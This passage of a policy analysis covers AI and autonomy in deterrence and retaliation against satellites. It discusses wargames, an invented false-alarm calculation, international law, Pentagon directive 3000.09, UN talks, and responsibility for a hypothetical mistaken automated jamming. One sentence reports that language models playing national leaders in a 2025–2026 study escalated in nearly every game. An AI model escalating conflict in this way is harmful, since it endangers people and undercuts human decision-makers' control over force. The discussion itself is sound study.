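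Much of this evidence comes from data in tables. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 interpretable models on a large collection of such data and notes that guidance on their performance is still limited. Orbital records have a similar form, so the results may apply better to judging a satellite's motion than to interpreting camera images or radio signals.

The 2020 claim therefore looks too pessimistic about combining performance with explainability. Achieving low vulnerability as well is harder. A model can be accurate and easy to explain on ordinary data but still fail when an adversary supplies false readings, and an intruder who can read the model's rules may learn exactly which readings to fake.

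### RAND's war game

Unlike the Sandia diagram, a war game can include an opponent who reacts. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND examined a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and US allies all had large numbers of AI and autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, published a move-by-move account the same year.

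China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyber attack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser, but this had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

China's AI next ordered a blockade of Japan with one destroyer at one port. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China moved to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, then shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, the fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered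 attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation. However, the published sequence of moves shows the role of misunderstanding more clearly than that of speed. The Americans could not tell what a machine-planned blockade was meant to achieve, and China may have thought it could destroy uncrewed ships and aircraft at little risk.

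RAND also judged that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines are exposed to the fighting, because people can stop to think and losing equipment creates less pressure for revenge. It judged the reverse, with machines making the decisions and people exposed, to be the most dangerous arrangement. In the game, Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the more dangerous one. However, the safer arrangement left China to decide when the conflict would escalate.

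Most satellites carry no crew, so attacks on them resemble the attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft in RAND's wargame. A defender that kept people in charge of decisions would have the arrangement RAND considered safest. But the Chinese submarine's crew in the wargame died in a response to losses that had killed nobody, and an attack on satellites could similarly lead to deaths on the ground. RAND also found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and a defender can't easily put crews in orbit.

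The evidence is limited. RAND calls its report exploratory and restricts it to conventional conflicts. The published findings don't include a comparable game without AI, so the same players might have escalated anyway. According to the Sasakawa account, war game results also depend on who takes part.

### Later experiments

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled experiment from early 2023, in which 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security advised a fictional nuclear power in a crisis with a rival. The organisers randomly divided them into two groups. Both faced a rival that used AI, but only one group received an assessment of the rival's AI capabilities. The rival's moves were fixed in advance and became steadily more aggressive.

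After the rival attacked intelligence satellites, warning radars and air bases, the group that knew little about its AI chose significantly harsher conventional strikes than the other group. These players hoped a show of strength would make up for what they did not know. In the opening crisis, the two groups had not differed significantly in how forceful their responses were or in how they combined diplomacy, economic pressure and military action. They also did not differ later in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

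CSIS presents the early results as evidence against the idea that AI is inherently escalatory. The experiment couldn't test that idea, because both groups faced a rival with AI. It tested only whether knowing about the rival's AI made a difference. With about 15 people in each group, a test would also miss a true difference between rates of 40% and 60% about four times in five.

Some players worried that cutting a rival's communications would make bad algorithms worse, because they would be working from old data. A state that jams satellites to slow an opponent down might therefore cause the misjudgement it was trying to avoid.

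Caution can also weaken deterrence. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared an American security council led by AI with one led by people in a simulated Taiwan crisis. The people acted more aggressively early on and told China that they considered its attack on a US satellite an act of war. China backed down against them but invaded Taiwan when it faced the more cautious AI. Two councils are too few to show that AI is generally too timid, and the AI authorised force to defend two of Taiwan's outlying islands, which the people refused to do.

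In the studies from 2025 and 2026 that come closest to a conflict between two AI-equipped sides, language models play national leaders. Payne's models escalated in nearly every game, but those in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* took opportunities to de-escalate until the organisers told one side to resolve a long-standing dispute on its own terms. Neither study resembles two militaries whose officers use AI to track and protect satellites, which is the most important arrangement to add to the Sandia model.

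### Do the attacks deterred outnumber the accidents?

If every clash is equally harmful, automation is worthwhile only if it deters more attacks than the mistaken retaliations it causes:

change in clashes per year = (added false alarms × chance that each triggers retaliation) − fall in the yearly chance of attack

Suppose that automation cuts the yearly chance of attack by 2 percentage points. It also adds four serious false alarms a year, each with a 1% chance of triggering retaliation:

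4 × 0.01 − 0.02 = +0.02

On average, the automation prevents one attack every 50 years but causes one mistaken retaliation every 25 years, so it makes matters worse. The numbers in this example and the table below are invented.

| Arrangement | Attacks prevented per year | Mistaken retaliations added per year | Change in clashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.020 | 0.040 | +0.020 |
| An independent sensor cuts the false alarms to one a year | 0.020 | 0.010 | −0.010 |
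| People investigate each alarm; the chance of retaliation falls to 0.1%, but the slower threat deters less | 0.015 | 0.004 | −0.011 |
| AI only dodges and reroutes, which deters less still | 0.010 | 0 | −0.010 |

Human investigation is worthwhile in this example even though it reduces the deterrent effect by a quarter. The last row assumes that nobody mistakes a dodge for an attack.

Clashes also differ in severity. If automation deters an episode of jamming but mistakenly causes a missile strike, counting the two equally is misleading. If a mistaken retaliation is ten times as harmful as the attack it was meant to deter, automation in the original example adds 0.40 units of harm a year and prevents only 0.02.

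The calculation so far also leaves out the other side's reactions. When an alarm leads one state to move satellites or raise its alert level, the rival's AI may raise an alarm in turn. If each alarm has a probability *q* of setting off another on the opposite side, the expected total is:

total alarms = initial alarms / (1 − q)

With four initial alarms, there will be an average of eight in total if *q* is 0.5, and five if clear explanations reduce *q* to 0.2. This supports the Sandia argument about explaining manoeuvres, although how much an explanation reduces *q* is unknown. The effect on the chance of attack is also unknown, because a change of 2 percentage points would be too small to detect in a few decades of records.

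### The best case on each side

The best argument that AI strengthens deterrence concerns identification, classification, prediction and the defensive part of directing action, because an attacker gains less if the defender notices the preparations, knows whose satellite is involved and keeps the service running. Players in the CSIS experiment also argued that an algorithm trained on real crises would rate war as unlikely, because war is rare. But this depends on the training data. Only a third of the encounters in Boumeftah and Kurt's simulation were benign, so a classifier trained on them could predict trouble far too often unless its designers corrected for this.

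There is also some evidence that automating punishment can strengthen deterrence. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia. Participants read different versions of a Russian warning not to intervene. An explicit nuclear threat was more credible than a vague one, and automating it sometimes made it even more credible or effective, although the results were inconsistent. Compared with a vague threat, the automated one also made the public see Russia as more dangerous and support higher military spending. The public, but not the politicians, thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely. Any added credibility in this scenario helped the invader, and Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their findings are no reason to adopt such systems.

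The best argument that AI makes escalation more likely is that it may misclassify an event, propose a poorly judged response or take harmful action without a further order. A misclassification does little damage if it leads to a phone call, but much more if it leads to jamming or a strike that the other side's AI then classifies as the start of an attack. AI may also make the threat of punishment less credible by helping attackers hide. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) lists the loss of confident attribution among the ways deterrence could fail. The paper does not test this, but a faster response helps little if nobody can identify the attacker.

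For satellites, the argument for defence is stronger than the argument for automatic retaliation because it does not depend on knowing what an opponent is thinking. Its main weakness is that an unexplained evasive manoeuvre could cause alarm, though publishing a flight plan could reduce this. The case for automatic retaliation rests largely on survey answers about nuclear threats, and the risk of using it depends on a false-alarm rate that nobody has measured in orbit.

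AI is also unlikely to cause a war by itself. A separate RAND study for the US Air Force concluded that a single technology is rarely the main cause when deterrence fails, and that the danger is greatest when several technologies combine to worsen older problems. Officers might be able to manage a false threat label if they can still call the other government and check another sensor. The same error would be much more dangerous if a cyber attack had cut the phone line and jamming had blinded the sensor just as an automatic response was about to begin.

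## What do law and policy require before a state retaliates?

International law lets a state use force to stop an armed attack or to prevent the next one, but not to punish an attack that is over. This is a problem for deterrence by punishment, because a government may threaten something it could not lawfully do. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held that declaring a readiness to use force is unlawful if that use of force would itself be unlawful.

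A state must follow the same rules whether an officer or a machine carries out its response. An AI system authorized to act would therefore have to stay within limits that depend partly on facts that sensors cannot detect, such as whether a diplomatic protest would have worked.

### Self-defence, countermeasures and reprisals

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, but Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs". A state that has suffered a lesser wrong can take countermeasures, which do not involve force but would normally break its obligations to the state responsible. In wartime, a state may in narrow circumstances answer a serious violation of the laws of war with a reprisal, an act that those laws would otherwise forbid.

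| | Self-defence | Countermeasures | Wartime reprisals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An armed attack or, on some views, an imminent one | Another state's breach of an obligation | An enemy's serious violation of the laws of war |
| Lawful aim | Halting or repelling the attack | Making the other state comply | Making the enemy obey the laws of war |
| Force allowed? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main conditions | Necessity, proportionality and a report to the UN Security Council | A prior demand, except in urgent cases; harm in proportion to the injury; an end once the other state complies | Last resort, proportionality, a high-level decision and an end once the enemy complies |

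Force in self-defence is necessary only if no peaceful measure would be enough. Proportionality depends mainly on how much force is needed to end the attack, and the response need not use the same kind of weapon. If one foreign satellite is firing projectiles, destroying it may be proportionate, but destroying its owner's whole constellation probably is not. The laws of war add a separate test, also called proportionality, which compares the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage. A strike could end an attack with little force and still fail this test if its debris threatened a crewed space station.

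Lawyers disagree about how early a state may act. Some read Article 51 literally and require an attack to have begun. The United States and Britain accept self-defence against an imminent attack, and supporters often cite an American formula from the 1840s, under which the need to act must leave "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A satellite that had opened fire on a neighbour and was turning towards the next one would easily meet that test, but Cosmos 2612's months of manoeuvring near ICEYE-X36 would be hard to fit into it.

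The usual guide to countermeasures is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The injured state should normally demand that the other side stop, and it should announce its planned response and offer to negotiate. Where possible, it should choose steps that it can reverse. A government can also respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats, which need no legal justification.

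Reprisals are less relevant than the name suggests. Under a 1970 UN declaration, states are to refrain from reprisals that involve force, so such reprisals are not available in peacetime. Once a war has begun, an enemy's military satellite is usually an ordinary military target, so a state does not need to justify attacking it as a reprisal. Treaties also prohibit reprisals against many targets, including civilians and, for states that have accepted the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, civilian property. The United States has not ratified the protocol.

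### What if the state blames the wrong country?

The closest precedent is the US attacks on Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a tanker under the US flag, and in April 1988 a mine badly damaged the warship USS *Samuel B. Roberts*. The United States blamed Iran and attacked the platforms each time, claiming self-defence.

In 2003 the ICJ decided that the United States had not proved its case. The burden of proof lay with the state that had used force. Searchers had found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched Iranian ones, but the court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". It also held that the second American response, part of a larger operation that sank Iranian ships, was out of proportion to a mine strike that had killed nobody. Iran still received no compensation, because its claim rested on a trade treaty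 that the court found the United States had not breached.

An AI system that identifies a likely culprit in orbit would often provide the same kind of evidence as those serial numbers. No treaty specifies what percentage of confidence would be enough. Some governments and lawyers argue that a state may act on a reasonable reading of the facts available at the time, even if that reading later turns out to be wrong. The ICJ was less forgiving in the Oil Platforms case, describing the requirement of necessity as "strict and objective".

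The consequences of a mistake are clearer for countermeasures. The International Law Commission's commentary warns that a state acts on its own assessment at its own risk. If it targets the wrong state, its countermeasure is a breach of international law and it owes reparation. A mistaken use of force is worse, because it may be an armed attack that gives the innocent state a right to defend itself. A state could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software, since its armed forces' actions count as its own whatever tools they use.

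States can pay compensation for a mistaken attack without admitting legal liability. The United States did so after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, agreeing in 1996 to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families.

A state that cannot identify the culprit can still protect its own satellites. In an extreme case, it could invoke a plea of necessity, which can excuse a breach of international law that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. For example, it might invoke the plea if it had to nudge an unidentified object off a collision course with a crewed station. The plea does not depend on who caused the danger, but it cannot justify retaliation.

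### When does interference become an armed attack?

In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, count as armed attacks that permit self-defence. The United States disagrees and holds that any unlawful use of force can trigger that right. No court has applied either view to a case involving a satellite, so the classifications in the table are judgements about which legal arguments would probably prevail.

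| Act | Probable classification | Response that is easiest to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming a communications link for a few minutes | Interference, possibly unlawful, but below an armed attack | Protest, a change of frequency, non-forcible countermeasures |
| Dazzling a camera temporarily | Much the same | Closing a shutter, protest, non-forcible countermeasures |
| Burning out a sensor with a laser | Probably a use of force; disputed as an armed attack | Countermeasures; force only if the damage is serious enough and more is expected |
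| Jamming missile-warning satellites in a nuclear crisis | Disputed, because nothing breaks but the consequences could be extreme | Restoring the warning; limited action against the jammer if the case for self-defence holds |
| Destroying a military satellite | A use of force and, for many lawyers, an armed attack | Necessary and proportionate force against a continuing threat |

Lawyers disagree about whether a hostile act must cause physical damage to justify self-defence. Those who say it must would not allow self-defence even against prolonged jamming. Others look at the effects, which depend on what the lost signal was used for. If jamming a navigation signal caused an airliner to crash, they would give the deaths much more weight than the lack of damage to the satellite.

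Another dispute is over whether an attack on one satellite is enough to justify self-defence. Satellites carry no crew and are not part of a state's territory, which supports a high threshold. But in the Oil Platforms case, the ICJ did not rule out that the mining of a single warship could justify self-defence. A military satellite resembles a warship in some ways, since both are valuable equipment that a government operates outside its territory. Some lawyers would also count a series of small attacks together, so that they could cross the threshold even if none did alone. If jamming is as frequent as US officials claim, this theory could allow a state to respond to routine interference with force.

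NATO has not set a fixed threshold. Its leaders declared in 2021 that attacks to, from or within space could lead the alliance to invoke its mutual defence clause, and that it would decide case by case. This preserves flexibility but gives an automated system no rule to apply.

In practice, European governments have responded to jamming with complaints. In 2024, several of them, along with Ukraine, reported interference with their satellites to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. The agency's regulations board asked Russia to stop the interference. The agency's constitution forbids harmful interference but gives military radio installations considerable freedom.

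An automatic jammer could in principle act within the rules on countermeasures if its jamming stayed below the level of force, targeted the responsible state, and stopped when that state's interference stopped. Locating the transmitter does not establish which state is responsible, since a private group or a third state might be operating it. If the target satellite also serves customers in other countries, a countermeasure against its owner does not excuse a breach of obligations towards those countries.

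### What the space treaties add

Article III of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires states to act in space in accordance with international law, including the UN Charter, so the rules on force apply in orbit. The treaty has no separate law of self-defence. Article IV forbids states to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. As West points out, it contains no general ban on conventional weapons there, so the presence of the American weapons announced in September 2026 does not in itself break the treaty, though the rules on force still govern their use.

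Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to show "due regard" for the interests of others, and to consult before any planned activity that they have reason to believe would cause potentially harmful interference with peaceful activities. There is time to consult before an anti-satellite test, which takes months to prepare, but not before a satellite dodges a threat with a few minutes' warning. A state could partly make up for this by publishing in advance the conditions under which its satellites move automatically and a contact who can answer questions. Due regard would also count against a system that protected one satellite by steering it into the path of a third country's.

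Article VII makes a launching state liable for damage that its space object does to another state or its people. The Liability Convention of 1972 makes that liability absolute for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim need not show that anyone was careless. For damage in space, the launching state pays only if it was at fault or people for whom it is responsible were.

The convention does not define fault. Suppose an AI system moves a military satellite to avoid a threat and the satellite hits another state's weather satellite. The weather satellite's government could point to an ignored collision warning or inadequate testing, but the state it is suing would hold the logs it needs, probably under military secrecy. The defending state could reply that its system behaved as a careful operator would have. It is unclear which argument would win, because no tribunal has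 ruled on fault for a collision in orbit. The only well-known claim under the convention followed the crash of the nuclear-powered Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 in northern Canada in 1978, for which the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. Canada did not have to prove fault because the debris had fallen on land.

The convention also applies poorly to jamming. It defines damage as death, injury or harm to property, so an hour of lost service probably doesn't count. It also covers only damage caused by space objects, and a jammer on the ground is not one.

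An international group of legal experts published the *Woomera Manual* in 2024 to state how international law applies to military activities in space. It covers peacetime, periods of tension and armed conflict. It treats the rules on self-defence and the laws of war as applying in orbit as they do elsewhere, which follows naturally from Article III of the Outer Space Treaty. But the manual is not a treaty, and states that agree the rules apply may still disagree about how much interference amounts to an armed attack. In *Visionary Versus Reactionary*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Bratu and Azcárate Ortega (2025) found no binding rules that explicitly address the use of AI in space.

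### When the satellite belongs to a company

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of companies, which they must authorise and continuously supervise. This goes further than the general rule, under which a private company's conduct counts as a state's only in limited circumstances, such as when the state directs or controls it.

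If someone attacks a company's satellite, it is not obvious which state is the victim. In the oil platforms case, the ICJ refused to equate an attack on a tanker with an attack on the United States when the ship did not fly the American flag, regardless of who owned it. Registration is the nearest equivalent to a flag for a satellite, because the Outer Space Treaty leaves jurisdiction with the state that registered it. The satellite ICEYE-X36, for example, has ties to Finland, the United States and Ukraine. All three might care about an attack on it, but they would not have the same legal claim. A state that was not itself attacked could use force in collective self-defence only if the victim state asked for help.

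An attack on a commercial satellite can be lawful. During an armed conflict, a company's satellite can become a military target if its use makes an effective contribution to military action and disabling it would bring a definite military advantage. This test depends on what the particular satellite is doing at the time, and the attacker must still weigh the harm to civilians who rely on it. In October 2022, a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that such "quasi-civilian" satellites could be legitimate targets for retaliation, which was too broad a claim given these limits. If the satellite's home state is not a party to the war, lawyers disagree about whether the attack would also be a use of force against that state.

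A company can also support the response by selling images or tracking data, but international law gives it no right of its own to jam another satellite as a countermeasure or to fight in self-defence. If a government ordered the jamming, it would be responsible under the ordinary rules. If the company acted alone, some lawyers would use Article VI to treat the jamming as the state's own act, while others would ask only whether the state had supervised the company properly. Under the first view, a badly configured commercial system could put its government in breach before any official knew the system had acted. Governments could reduce that risk by writing a ban on automatic interference into companies' licences.

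### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

International law does not require a person to approve each use of force. The main American policy on that subject is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen.

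The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, but the weapon can then operate without a human in the loop. Its *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Pre-delegation is therefore compatible with the directive if the person who sets the conditions has exercised enough judgement.

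US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, the phrase has no formal or agreed definition, and the United States said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting. That vagueness is reasonable for a weapon that operates for an hour in a known area, but less so for a satellite that may stay in orbit for years while nearby satellites and the political situation change. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or to stop or ask for more input. For weapons in orbit, this suggests that permission to use force should expire.

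Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military puts it into service. Among other things, they check that the weapon allows for human judgement, that tests reflect realistic conditions and an enemy's countermeasures, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

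The directive covers kinetic and non-kinetic force, but it excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. The table applies the directive's wording to hypothetical American systems.

| System | Covered by the directive? | Senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| An unarmed satellite that dodges by itself | No | No |
| Software that autonomously attacks a ground station's network | No, as a cyberspace capability | No |
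| A satellite that jams others without approval | Yes | Possibly not; non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment can be exempt |
| An armed escort that destroys approaching objects while an operator can intervene | Yes | Unclear; there is an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles |
| A weapon that selects and destroys satellites in retaliation | Yes | Yes, unless the Deputy Secretary waives it |

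The exemption for jamming applies only if the weapon also complies with a separate directive on non-lethal weapons, and 3000.09 does not mention satellite jammers. The exemption for escorts covers the defence of "remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels", but it is unclear whether these include satellites. Unlike the exemption for crewed platforms, it does not require the attack to be time-critical. An exempt weapon must still meet the standard of human judgement and undergo a legal review. But jamming and cyber operations, the actions a military is most likely to automate in orbit, may face less scrutiny from senior officials than a weapon that destroys things.

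The directive's exclusion of cyber operations looks especially arbitrary in space. An intruder could disable a satellite by sending it false commands, with much the same result as hitting it with a projectile and possibly less warning. Such an attack would still be subject to the UN Charter and the laws of war, but not to the directive's safeguards.

Outsiders also can't tell how the Pentagon applies these rules. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department shares little information about specific weapons. No public information establishes whether the weapons announced in September 2026 are autonomous or went through the review.

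### Has the directive changed?

The 2023 version of the directive was still in force in June 2026, when President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The update must help the military adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum also calls for faster adoption and for reliable, controllable systems. The 2023 version is the latest readily available, although the Pentagon may have issued a newer one.

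Two proposals for the update would matter for satellites. Just Security calls for clearer limits on what counts as a "specific target group", because the current examples, such as a particular formation of tanks, don't settle difficult cases. An order to engage "any satellite that comes within 10 kilometres" describes a class of targets, so a weapon that followed it would probably be autonomous. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring AI that classifies threats and proposes responses under the directive, even when the final weapon is an ordinary jammer.

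Congress may also write parts of the policy into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would require human supervision, a means of intervening, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a register of failures and near misses. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion, and neither had become law when Liang wrote. The records might be the most useful part for a satellite weapon, since investigators can't recover a destroyed spacecraft to find out why it fired.

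### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions on using them, and Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate draft that Liang describes would go further by prohibiting AI and autonomous systems from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

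A promise about "the decision to use" nuclear weapons still allows AI to classify a missile warning from satellites or draw up the options, so a person could make the final decision while relying entirely on AI's interpretation of events. The 2022 commitment is broader because it also covers actions that inform the decision. The Senate draft does not include a senator's separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

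Russia was not a party to any of these commitments, and none of them covers conventional retaliation in space. A government could observe them all and still let a machine destroy another country's satellite. Governments presumably treat nuclear weapons differently because of the scale of the harm they can cause. But an attack on a satellite that serves nuclear forces could lead to a decision about using nuclear weapons, which governments have promised to leave to humans.

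### UN negotiations on autonomous weapons and space

The UN holds separate talks on autonomous weapons and space weapons. Those on autonomous weapons fall under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to develop an instrument over the next two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group developing the instrument will also recommend whether it should be binding.

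About 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the procedure also forced diplomats to cancel several formal meetings. The month before, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, where no single country has a veto.

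China has taken a middle position in these talks. It has supported a ban on what it calls unacceptable autonomous weapons, but defines them so narrowly that the ban would not cover many systems under development. For example, a weapon counts as unacceptable only if nobody can stop it once it starts.

Any new instrument may do little for satellites because the mandate concerns lethal weapons, and a machine that jams an uncrewed satellite may kill nobody. One of the convention's existing protocols has a similar gap. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes, it covers blinding lasers, but it protects human eyesight and not a satellite's camera.

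China and Russia have long proposed a treaty banning weapons in orbit and the use of force against space objects. The United States objects that nobody could verify it and that it would not stop countries from building ground-based anti-satellite missiles. European governments have mostly preferred rules about behaviour, partly because a repair satellite and a weapon can look alike. In 2022 the UN General Assembly called on states to stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, by 155 votes to 9, with China and Russia among those against. European Union members have pledged not to conduct such tests.

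The UN Security Council could not agree even to reaffirm the existing ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit. Russia vetoed a resolution to do so in April 2024, arguing that it should have covered all weapons in space, and China abstained. A UN working group on preventing an arms race in space is due to continue until 2028, but Bratu and Azcárate Ortega wrote in 2025 that multilateral debates had not yet explored AI's role in space security in any detail.

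## Where should responsibility for retaliation sit?

Retaliation should wait for an order from someone who has time to check the evidence and is free to refuse. If a government authorises retaliation in advance, the people who wrote and approved that authorisation should answer for the consequences. Officers on duty should answer only for what they could have checked. Some philosophers doubt that any such division of responsibility can be fair, because a machine that learns may act in ways that nobody chose or foresaw.

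### Four kinds of responsibility

After a mistaken strike, investigators would have to determine who had the authority to order or forbid it, who had a duty to check the evidence, who deserves blame or punishment, and who must repair the harm, for example by paying compensation.

Responsibility for retaliation can fall on different parties, depending on whether it means authority, a duty to check the evidence, blame, or a duty to make reparation. Authority comes with an office. The duty to check falls on whoever has access to the evidence, and a president who can order jamming can't inspect the data behind a classifier. Blame depends on what a person knew and could have done. The state owes reparation for its forces' unlawful acts even if no individual was at fault.

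Suppose a supplier hides a fault in a classifier, and a president who trusts the output orders the jamming of the wrong satellite. The president had the authority to give the order, the supplier deserves most of the blame, and the state owes compensation. An official who approved the classifier without testing it neglected a duty to check it.

A government can assign liability for damages in advance, but not criminal guilt. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some forms of legal liability require only causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A regulation that made watch officers criminally responsible for everything a system did on their shift would be unfair and hard to enforce.

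People can also owe an explanation without deserving blame. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) gives the example of a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the risk. The climber and a ranger die. The commander may have made the right decision but still has to explain it, and perhaps apologise. A leader who retaliates on good evidence that later proves wrong is in much the same position.

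### What each candidate could know, prevent and refuse

| Candidate | What they could know | What they could prevent | Could they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | The political situation; little about the software unless advisers explain it | The whole policy | Yes |
| Military commander | The state of the alert and any limits that testers reported | Use of the system in that operation | Partly; a commander can report that a system is unfit but must normally obey lawful orders |
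| Watch officer | What the screen shows | One action, if there is time | Often only on paper |
| Author of the rule | Which conditions trigger the action, but not the facts of a future event | Careless conditions and missing limits | Usually, by advising against the rule |
| Developer and approving official | Training data, error rates and test results | Release of an unfit system | The official can withhold approval; an engineer can object or resign |
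| The state | In principle, everything the others know | All of it | Yes, but only through the people above |

The head of government is the obvious person to order retaliation, because retaliation may start a war. Criminal law already places a similar responsibility on leaders. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court limits the crime of aggression to people who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action, which would normally exclude a watch officer. But a leader who sees only an AI system's threat label and confidence percentage knows no more than the watch officer does. The leader's authority is useful only if staff pass on the doubts about an assessment as well as its conclusion.

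Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor cited by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, lists what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. The list includes how accurate the weapon is compared with one under human control, whether it can comply with the laws of war in that setting, how much supervision it needs, whether staff can switch it off at once, whether an enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can assess all this simply because a procedure requires them to.

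Existing law on command responsibility also fits machines poorly. It can hold commanders criminally responsible if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A classifier can't commit a crime, so prosecutors would have to show that the commander's own decision to use it was criminal.

Whoever writes a retaliation rule has months to think but does not know what will happen, while the watch officer knows more about the event but may have only seconds to decide. If the state is liable for mistakes, victims can seek compensation without first identifying the person at fault, but individuals have little reason to be careful unless they also face consequences.

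### A debris strike mistaken for an attack

Suppose a fragment too small to track hits one of Country B's military communications satellites in geostationary orbit during a declared alert, and the satellite stops transmitting. One of Country A's satellites has been drifting about 40 kilometres away for several days, and Country B doesn't know why.

Country B's AI system correctly identifies the silent satellite and its neighbour. It then classifies the failure as an attack by Country A, with 93% confidence. It also correctly predicts that Country A's satellite could not reach another of Country B's for at least two days. A second AI system recommends jamming Country A's satellite for an hour. The government approved a rule six months earlier that allows the jammer to respond during an alert to any attack the classifier rates above 90%, so the jammer starts without a further order.

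Country A's satellite also relays distress calls. One ship's call does not get through, and two sailors die. A month later, investigators find that the silent satellite's last telemetry shows a jolt matching a debris strike. The jamming was retaliation, since it could not restore Country B's service and there was no attack to stop.

The 93% was misleading from the start. Suppose that the developers trained the classifier on simulated failures, half of which were attacks. A score of 93% then means that the evidence is about 13.3 times as likely after an attack as after an accident (0.93 / 0.07). If only one real failure in 1,000 is an attack, the same evidence gives a much lower probability:

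13.3 / (13.3 + 999) ≈ 1.3%

Attacks may be more common during an alert. But even if they caused one failure in 20, the probability would be only about 41%.

| Role | What went wrong | Who had a duty to check |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | The display gave no warning that it left out small debris | Its designers and the staff who accepted it |
| Classifying | The 93% assumed that half of all failures are attacks | The developer and the approving official |
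| Predicting | Nothing; the forecast was right | Nobody failed here |
| Proposing | The system had no data on who else used the satellite | The staff who supplied its target data |
| Acting | One classifier's output was enough to start the jamming, although there were two days to investigate | The author of the rule and whoever approved it |

The head of government had the authority to approve the rule, and a commander activated it by declaring the alert. Neither chose Country A's satellite as a target. The official who approved the rule deserves a large share of the blame for never asking how many of the training examples were attacks, unless the developer concealed the answer. The author of the rule is to blame either way, because anyone who read it could see that it did not require a second source or account for the time available.

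The head of government may deserve little blame if advisers presented the rule as safe, but still has to explain why the government allowed a machine to retaliate. Country B owes Country A reparation for acting against the wrong state, even if an inquiry clears every individual.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

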